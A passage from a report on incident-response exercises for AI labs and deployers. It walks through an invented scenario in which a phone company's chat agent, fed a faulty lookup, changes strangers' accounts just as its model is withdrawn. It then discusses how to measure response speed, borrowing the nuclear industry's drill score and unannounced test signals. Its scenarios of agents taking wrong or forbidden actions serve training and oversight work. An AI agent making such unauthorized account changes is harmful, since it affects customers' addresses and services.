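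A deployer might have coped by switching to a different model. The order named only two families of Anthropic's models, and Lawfare wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But a second model helps only if the deployer has tested its agent with that model, and the next withdrawal could affect both.

Labs, as well as governments, can cut off or restrict a model that a deployer relies on. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a plan for incidents in which a lab might allow only vetted customers to use a model or restrict what the model can do on its own. If the lab in the first exercise had been selling Larch, a sensible decision to withdraw it would have disrupted the deployers using it.

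### A phone company's bad afternoon

In the second invented scenario, a phone company called Tern uses an AI agent to answer customers' chats. The agent can change addresses and plans and order replacement phones. Since an update the previous night, Tern's own software has sometimes failed to find an account by number. When that happens, it searches by surname and ZIP code and may return a stranger's account, which the agent then changes. Nothing is wrong with the model, but partway through the exercise a government order forces its provider to withdraw it.

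Combining two unrelated failures in an hour is useful because it can mislead participants, though it may seem unfair. When the model becomes unavailable, the wrong changes stop, and people may think the problem is over. Then Tern's software switches to a backup model, which uses the same faulty lookup.

The objectives again name a person and a time:

1. The shift supervisor switches off the agent's power to change accounts within 15 minutes of the second complaint.
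2. Within 30 minutes of losing the model, the operations manager has staff working from a priority list, and the contract manager has sent the provider a written report.

The exercise has eight players: two customer service workers, the shift supervisor, an on-call engineer, the operations manager, the contract manager, a lawyer and a press officer. Four others run it: a facilitator, a technical controller, an observer and someone who plays the customers and the provider. The scenario lasts 70 minutes.

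| Minute | Inject | What the planners hope to see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A customer phones because her new phone went to an address where she has never lived | The service worker reports it as well as apologizing |
| 6 | A second customer has a plan he never asked for, and the chat log shows the agent confirming it | The supervisor turns off account changes by minute 21 |
| 20 | The engineer receives a list of 640 account changes since midnight | The team checks a sample and saves the records |
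| 25 | The model stops answering, and the provider's status page gives no return date | The operations manager starts the manual process |
| 30 | The provider's named contact has left, and its support line sends an automatic reply | The contract manager tries another route and reports in writing |
| 40 | Tern's software switches to the backup model | The engineer confirms that it can't change accounts either |
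| 50 | A customer posts that a stranger has her address | The press officer and lawyer produce a message in ten minutes |
| 60 | The provider calls back with no date and asks for Tern's logs | The lawyer decides what Tern may send |

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The supervisor could shut down the whole chat service, disconnect the model or take away the agent's ability to change accounts. Taking away that ability is usually the best first step because it ends the harm, leaves the chats and logs intact, and lets the agent keep answering questions about opening hours. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework recommends disabling an agent's tools during containment. It also assigns incident detection to the organization using the model, so Tern shouldn't expect the provider to notice that phones are going to the wrong houses.

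The framework needs some adapting because much of it concerns attackers, and nobody is attacking Tern. Its entry for agents that take unexpected actions gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when a user says thanks.

In the exercise, the supervisor uses their own login to switch off a test agent connected to fake accounts, which shows whether the switch needs an engineer's permission. The supervisor should be allowed to do this without asking, since disabling account changes for 20 minutes by mistake does Tern very little harm.

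The engineer then saves what the agent received and wrote, the time, the model's name and version, the session number and every account change the agent attempted. The framework notes that a model may respond differently to the same input, so the original output matters. It matters even more here because Tern can't run the model again once the provider has withdrawn it. Tern should also ask the provider in writing to keep its own records.

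The engineer doesn't yet know how many of the 640 changes were wrong. If a random sample of 50 contains four errors, the best estimate is about 51, but the true number could plausibly be from about 15 to 120. Even the low end means the problem affects more than two customers. Checking all 640 accounts at three minutes each would take 32 staff hours, so the operations manager has to decide who will do it while the queue grows.

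### Working by hand

A tabletop player can easily say "we'd go back to manual", so Tern uses staff cards modeled on the Emergo exercises to limit how much people can do at once.

Suppose the agent normally handles 120 chats an hour. Tern has 12 people available, and each chat takes a person eight minutes, so they can handle 90 an hour. The queue grows by 30 chats every hour, even before anyone starts checking the 640 accounts. The operations manager might put lost phones and wrong account changes first, and ask customers with questions about plans to come back tomorrow. The two service workers should handle at least one request by hand in a test account during the exercise, because they may never have done so if they joined after Tern began using the agent.

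Tern could get through an afternoon this way, but the June withdrawal lasted 19 days. Closing the gap of 30 chats takes four more people working 12-hour days, or 912 staff hours over the 19 days. After the scenario, the facilitator can ask the operations manager where those hours would come from. Tern might use a second provider, hire temporary workers or accept worse service, but someone should choose in advance.

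### Telling the provider and the customers

The contract manager should report what happened, when it started and what Tern has switched off, with two or three examples. The report shouldn't blame the model, because Tern doesn't know that the model is at fault, and in this scenario it isn't. The Code of Practice asks labs to tell customers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The contract manager can ask for one today, test it, and keep the contact details somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent.

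Most of the deadlines in the earlier table concern labs. The draft EU guidance would give deployers of high-risk systems 24 hours to inform their providers, but an agent that changes phone plans may never count as high-risk. Tern can still voluntarily adopt a shorter deadline, since informing its provider takes only a phone call.

Tern's legal deadline is more likely to come from privacy law, because a stranger may now have a customer's address. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that every US state has a data breach notification law and that the EU has strict timelines of its own. Before the exercise, the company's lawyer should look up the deadlines for the places where Tern has customers and print them on a card, so that nobody has to start looking for them at minute 50.

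The press officer and lawyer might send something like this to the owners of all 640 accounts:

"Our automated assistant changed some customers' accounts today without their permission. Yours may be one of them. Please check your address and plan. If anything looks wrong, call us and a person will fix it. We'll write again by noon tomorrow."

In the message, Tern admits to not knowing everything and promises a second message at a fixed time. The observer should note how long the two spend arguing over the phrase "without their permission".

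### Debriefing the phone company

The debriefing takes 50 minutes. The facilitator comes from outside customer operations because the group needs to discuss the operations manager's choices.

| Minutes | What the facilitator says | What to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "How was that? Could the people who took the calls go first?" | Whether the service workers felt able to report a pattern after two complaints |
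| 10 | "What would you keep, what would you change, and how?" | Problems that several people noticed separately |
| 12 | "I saw you look into the second complaint before turning off account changes. I was worried that more phones were going out. How were you weighing it up?" | Fear of blame for a false alarm, or doubt about who had the power |
| 10 | "When the model went down, I heard someone say that at least the problem had stopped. That worried me, because nobody had found the cause. What did the rest of you think?" | Who knew that a backup model would take over |
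| 8 | "What would have gone wrong if this had lasted until next month?" | Staff, money and suppliers that the plan takes for granted |
| 5 | "Who will fix each of these, and by when?" | A name that belongs to someone in the room, or someone to call today |

If the supervisor did switch off the changes at once, the facilitator should ask what made that easy.

Tern might make three repairs after the exercise. The supervisor gets a switch that works for every model the agent might use, the contract manager gets a tested second way to reach the provider, and the engineer blocks any account change that doesn't match an account number. The third repair matters most because it prevents the problem for customers who never hear about it. Tern tests the repairs five weeks later. A different supervisor uses the switch on a weekend shift, someone else calls the provider, and an engineer tries to make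 the lookup fail again.

### What the exercises cost in staff hours

The hours below are estimates based on the schedules above. They leave out the repairs, which could easily cost more than the exercise.

| Work | Lab | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Players, including the pre-briefing and debriefing | 21 | 18 |
| Facilitator, controller and observers on the day, plus the deployer's role-player | 14 | 11 |
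| Planning and building test systems | 30 | 20 |
| Report and follow-up | 6 | 5 |
| Retests | 8 | 6 |
| Total staff hours | 79 | 60 |

The lab's executive spends only two of those hours, which may be the most useful number to mention when inviting them. Planning takes the most time for both organizations, but part of it only has to be done once, because the lab can reuse its fake logs and Tern can keep its test accounts.

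The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletops with different scenarios. Four exercises as large as this one would take the lab 316 staff hours a year. It could instead hold one full exercise, ideally before it starts testing a much more capable model, and three short ones. In a short exercise, the planners send the clues and the harmless messages, stop when someone pages the incident lead or the hour runs out, and hold a half-hour debriefing. With four players and two organizers, that takes about 20 staff hours, which brings the year's total to 139. The short version leaves out the executive and the lawyer but still tests the part of the response that failed at OpenAI.

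## How to measure whether an exercise changed the response

The lab testing Larch will hold retests on January 20 that will show whether three repairs work, but not whether its staff would handle a real incident better than before. To measure that, the lab has to time people's responses to warnings both before and after the exercise, and roughly estimate how they would have done without it. The standard forms and most published studies of tabletops include neither the timing nor the estimate.

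### What the usual forms measure

CISA's *Participant Feedback Form* (2023), a version of a FEMA sample form, mostly measures what Kirkpatrick calls reaction. Participants rate eight statements from 1 to 5, most of them about the session, such as whether the scenario was plausible and whether the right people came. The last statement is that they are now "better prepared", which they can't know yet.

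Other forms come a little closer to measuring change. On Hawaii Homeland Security's *Participant Feedback Form* (2021), people list the actions they will take because of the exercise, so someone could check later whether they took them. CISA's *Exercise Feedback Form* (2023) includes a question about whether the organization has implemented "any" of the action items, so an organization that fixed one fault out of 20 could answer "yes".

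In DomPrep's *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises*, two executives of an exercise company rightly complain that FEMA's form isn't tied to the exercise's objectives. But the weighted score they propose instead still consists of participants' opinions. It also gives points when people agree that the exercise revealed a gap, so an organization that had closed all its gaps would lose points.

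Researchers haven't done much better. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) screened 140 papers and reviewed the 14 that dealt with team exercises for IT or industrial systems. Only three covered assessing the people involved, and one of those was about facilitators' mistakes. Only one had a structured method, in which observers scored trainees on qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mainly through discussions and surveys, and none reported using a specific research method.

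The review describes no study that followed participants into a later real incident. Such a study may exist, because the reviewers didn't count this separately and searched one database up to July 2023, but following participants this way isn't normal practice.

### Four measures a lab or deployer can use

| Measure | How to calculate it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to authority | Minutes from when the first signal was visible until someone who may pause the system knows about it | Starting the clock when somebody finally recognizes the problem |
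| Correct classification | The share of dangerous signals that staff escalate, and the share of harmless ones that they don't | Combining the two shares |
| Repairs that work | Corrective actions that passed a retest, divided by all those due by now | Counting every closed item as a success |
| Real minor incidents | The first two measures, taken from outages, near misses and odd alerts | Leaving out the ones nobody escalated at the time |

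Measured response time can vary greatly depending on which event starts the clock. OpenAI's response took about five and a half hours from the July 19 alert, but about eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board.

Signals that nobody escalates have no escalation time, so an average leaves them out. Suppose staff escalate three of five signals, after 12, 25 and 40 minutes, and miss the other two. The average of the three is 26 minutes, but the median of all five is 40 minutes if the lab counts the missed signals as slower than the rest. The lab should report that median along with the share of signals escalated within the time limit.

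A single accuracy score for harmless signals and real problems can hide a useless response. If 45 of 50 signals are harmless, an engineer who ignores all 50 is right 90 percent of the time but misses all five real problems. The repair rate is the share of due repairs that have passed a retest. If ten are due and the team has closed eight, but only five have passed, the rate is 50 percent.

Real minor incidents are the best evidence of the four, because nobody staged them. *Clean Slate* (McAlinn, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Denver that set out to compare a measles drill, using a mock patient, with its experience in clinical practice. A lab could likewise compare its drills with real incidents in which agents hit a forbidden address or use the wrong credentials. If staff take 15 minutes to respond in drills but three hours in real incidents on an ordinary workday, the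 lab should treat three hours as the better estimate of its response time.

### The nuclear industry's drill score

US nuclear plants have reported a score like this since around 2000. It covers three tasks in an emergency: classifying how serious it is, notifying state or local authorities, and recommending how to protect the public, for example by evacuation. Each time a drill or a real event calls for one of these tasks, the plant has an "opportunity". The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the formula, which covers the previous eight quarters:

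drill and exercise performance = (opportunities handled on time and accurately ÷ all opportunities) × 100

At 90 percent or above, the plant manages its own corrections. Below 90 percent, the regulator increases its oversight, and below 70 percent, it gets involved in the corrections.

NEI (2013), a guideline from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the detailed definitions. "On time" generally means within 15 minutes. For a classification, the 15 minutes start when instruments show that the plant has crossed an emergency threshold, even if the operators haven't noticed. In one of the guideline's examples, a plant handled 75 of 84 opportunities properly (89.3 percent), one fewer than it needed to be above the performance threshold.

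A newer edition has applied since January 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, but the score is still in use. The NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026) tells inspectors to check that plants made the first outside notification within 15 minutes.

An AI lab should copy four of the rules in NEI's 2013 edition:

1. The plant names in advance the drills that will count.
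2. It can't remove an opportunity because the staff did badly.
3. If a controller coaches someone to the right answer, the opportunity counts as a failure.
4. Declaring an emergency when the plant hasn't crossed any threshold is also a failure, so staff can't score well by declaring one every time.

The 90 percent threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed exercise inspections from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that every opportunity was a success unless inspectors had reported a problem. They counted 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a 96 percent success rate. They then used the square root of that rate as its standard deviation, which is incorrect, and the NRC concedes that the method may not be rigorous. A typical plant has about 60 opportunities a year, so chance alone would usually move its two-year score by only about 2 points. This makes the 90 percent threshold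 more lenient than it looks, but a rough threshold that everyone knows beforehand is still more useful than none.

The NRC also tested the score on data from 70 plants. The score generally identified the plants whose emergency preparedness the agency already thought was getting worse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that the score matches the regulator's opinion. The test doesn't show that plants with high scores do better in real emergencies or that their drills are the reason for the scores.

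The score is harder to use for AI. A nuclear plant has written thresholds for each class of emergency, while many labs are only beginning to write theirs. A lab also has far fewer scored opportunities. In a year, it might run one full exercise with four opportunities (escalating, deciding on a pause, saving the logs and drafting a notice) and three short exercises with one each. Those seven are too few to show a trend.

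### Sending test signals without warning

A lab can get more opportunities to measure its response by sending test signals, which are invented warnings that reach staff during ordinary work. Health officials in New York did something similar with actors. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports 95 unannounced visits to 49 emergency departments by people pretending to have symptoms of measles or MERS. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78 percent of the drills, and the median time before the patient got a mask was a minute and a half. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 more drills in the first half of 2026.

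The signals must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports on 50 drills at community health centers in New York. Staff passed 49 of them, so no training program could have raised the score much. A lab should first try its signals on a few engineers and keep the ones that about half of them escalate.

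Drill messages should normally include the word "exercise," but test signals can't, so the lab needs other protections. A controller on duty knows about every signal and cancels the test if a real incident begins. Anyone who can pause the system learns that the warning is a test as soon as it reaches them, before anyone stops a training run or calls the government. If an engineer can stop a system without asking anyone, the signal should concern a test agent, so that stopping it does no harm. Nobody outside the company should receive a signal without agreeing to it.

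Staff should know that tests will happen, in which months, and who will see the results, but not the exact day. Companies that send their employees fake phishing emails have learned that these tests can cause resentment. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study that included interviews with 25 employees, found that phishing tests with embedded training can leave people confused or overconfident. The content matters too. In one of the experiments listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), the most tempting fake email involved a pornographic scam. A lab shouldn't send a fake message about layoffs or a colleague's suicide, even though it would probably get a quick response.

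The biggest danger of test signals is that staff start to treat real warnings as tests. If a lab sends 20 alarming test signals in a year with two real incidents, an engineer who sees an alarming message can reasonably assume it's fake, because tests outnumber real incidents ten to one. It helps to make the test signals look like ordinary, ambiguous alerts, since a busy lab has hundreds of those. The lab also needs a rule that everyone treats a signal as real until the controller says otherwise. If responses to real alerts slow down after the tests begin, the lab should stop sending them.

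### Nine of 20 before, 16 of 20 after

Suppose a lab sends 20 dangerous test signals in the six months before it starts a program of exercises, and 20 in the six months after. Staff escalate 9 of the first 20 in time and 16 of the second 20. The success rate rises from 45 to 80 percent, a difference of 35 percentage points. The usual formula for an approximate 95 percent interval is:

difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

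Here p₁ is 0.45, p₂ is 0.80, and n₁ and n₂ are both 20. The square root is 0.143, so the interval is 35 ± 28 points, or 7 to 63. A method designed for small samples gives about 5 to 58 points.

The lab has fairly good evidence that its staff now escalate more of these signals in time, but a poor idea of how many more. The interval runs from 7 points, which would be hard to notice, to 63, which would be a very large change. The result is also fragile, because if two of the 16 successes had been late, the interval would run from −5 to 55 and include zero.

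The formula is valid only if the signals are independent tests, and they may not be, because people on the same shift may tend to succeed or fail together. If each shift gets four signals and results within a shift have a modest correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 70. Spreading the signals over more shifts would narrow it.

If staff escalated 3 of 20 harmless signals before the program and 10 of 20 after it, that share also rose by 35 points, and the team may just have learned to escalate more of everything.

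Even a solid improvement might have nothing to do with the exercises, for the same reasons that weaken the before-and-after studies of hospitals. Staff may also have learned from the first 20 test signals, or the second 20 may have been easier. The lab can guard against an easier second set by writing all 40 signals in advance and shuffling them. Even then, better responses to test signals don't show that a real incident would do less harm.

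### Staggering the start

The simplest way to deal with most of these other explanations is to start the program with some teams before others, as Scotland's maternity trial did with hospitals. A lab can divide its on-call teams into two groups, toss a coin to decide which starts first, and send test signals to both throughout. The group still waiting serves as the comparison.

Suppose the early group gets the results above, and the late group improves too:

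| | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Early group | 9 of 20 (45%), before its exercises | 16 of 20 (80%), after they begin |
| Late group | 9 of 20 (45%), before its exercises | 13 of 20 (65%), still waiting |

The early group improved by 35 points and the late group by 20, so the best estimate is that the program caused 15 points of the early group's improvement and the other 20 would have happened without it.

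This estimate is fairer but much less precise, with an interval from about −26 to 56 points. To reliably detect a 15-point effect, the lab would need about 300 signals for each of the four results in the table, or 1,200 in all, which would take up nearly all of its engineers' time. Several labs could pool their results. A single lab can still learn something from whether the late group catches up once its exercises start.

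Phishing researchers can run larger studies because a fake email costs almost nothing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent more than 13,000 of them over a year, with the first round before any mandatory training. The researchers randomly split employees into 30 groups, partly so that colleagues in the same department would be less likely to warn each other. An AI lab has to keep each on-call team together, so it should use different signals for different teams and ask people not to discuss them until the month is over.

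A staggered start mainly measures the effect of practice. If the early group's exercise leads to a button that lets support staff page security, the late group gets the button too, so the comparison doesn't measure the button's benefit. The lab should still make repairs everywhere at once, because it would be wrong to leave a dangerous fault in place for a cleaner result. It should use retests to judge the repairs.

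### When people are judged by the score

If a manager's bonus depends on how many signals the team escalates in time, the manager can raise the score without improving the response. They can choose easy signals, send them when the best engineer is on duty, or reveal the date in advance. The NRC foresaw that a plant could coach one small team in "dress rehearsals" and then use it for every drill, so it added a second score, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years. A plant needs at least 80 percent to avoid extra attention.

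Some NRC staff also worried that a plant with a falling score could schedule extra drills to raise it. The agency eventually decided that this was an advantage, because it wanted plants to practice more. That reasoning applies to a lab only if the extra drills are as hard as the others.

A badly chosen measure can make the response worse. The NRC separately counts unplanned emergency shutdowns of reactors, including those that operators start by hand. Some in the industry warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should, because the shutdown would count against the plant. The agency tested a replacement for six months but kept the original measure, since the new one would probably have missed some shutdowns. A lab that counts every pause of a training run as a failure would give its engineers the same reason to hesitate before pausing one.

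A lab also needs a rule for scoring pauses that turn out to be unnecessary. NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency Following a Retraction* (2019) is the nuclear industry's proposed guidance on how to count an emergency that a plant declares and later retracts. A lab should judge the decision to pause by what the person could have known at the time, and should write that rule down before the first case comes up.

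The NRC considered scoring plants on whether they finished corrective actions on time, but dropped the idea because plants defined "on time" so differently. The measure works within a single lab, which can set one definition for all its teams, but it would be a poor way to compare labs.

Nuclear plants mostly score their own drills, but inspectors check every real emergency and a sample of the drills. The US is also relying more on companies for security drills, which plants will lead themselves from 2028, according to *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026). An AI lab may have no outside inspector, so someone from another department should choose the signals and score them, and an outsider should rescore a sample each year.

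Managers should use the results to decide what to repair and practice next. They should keep the results out of individual performance reviews, because engineers who could lose a raise for missing a test signal will learn to spot tests.
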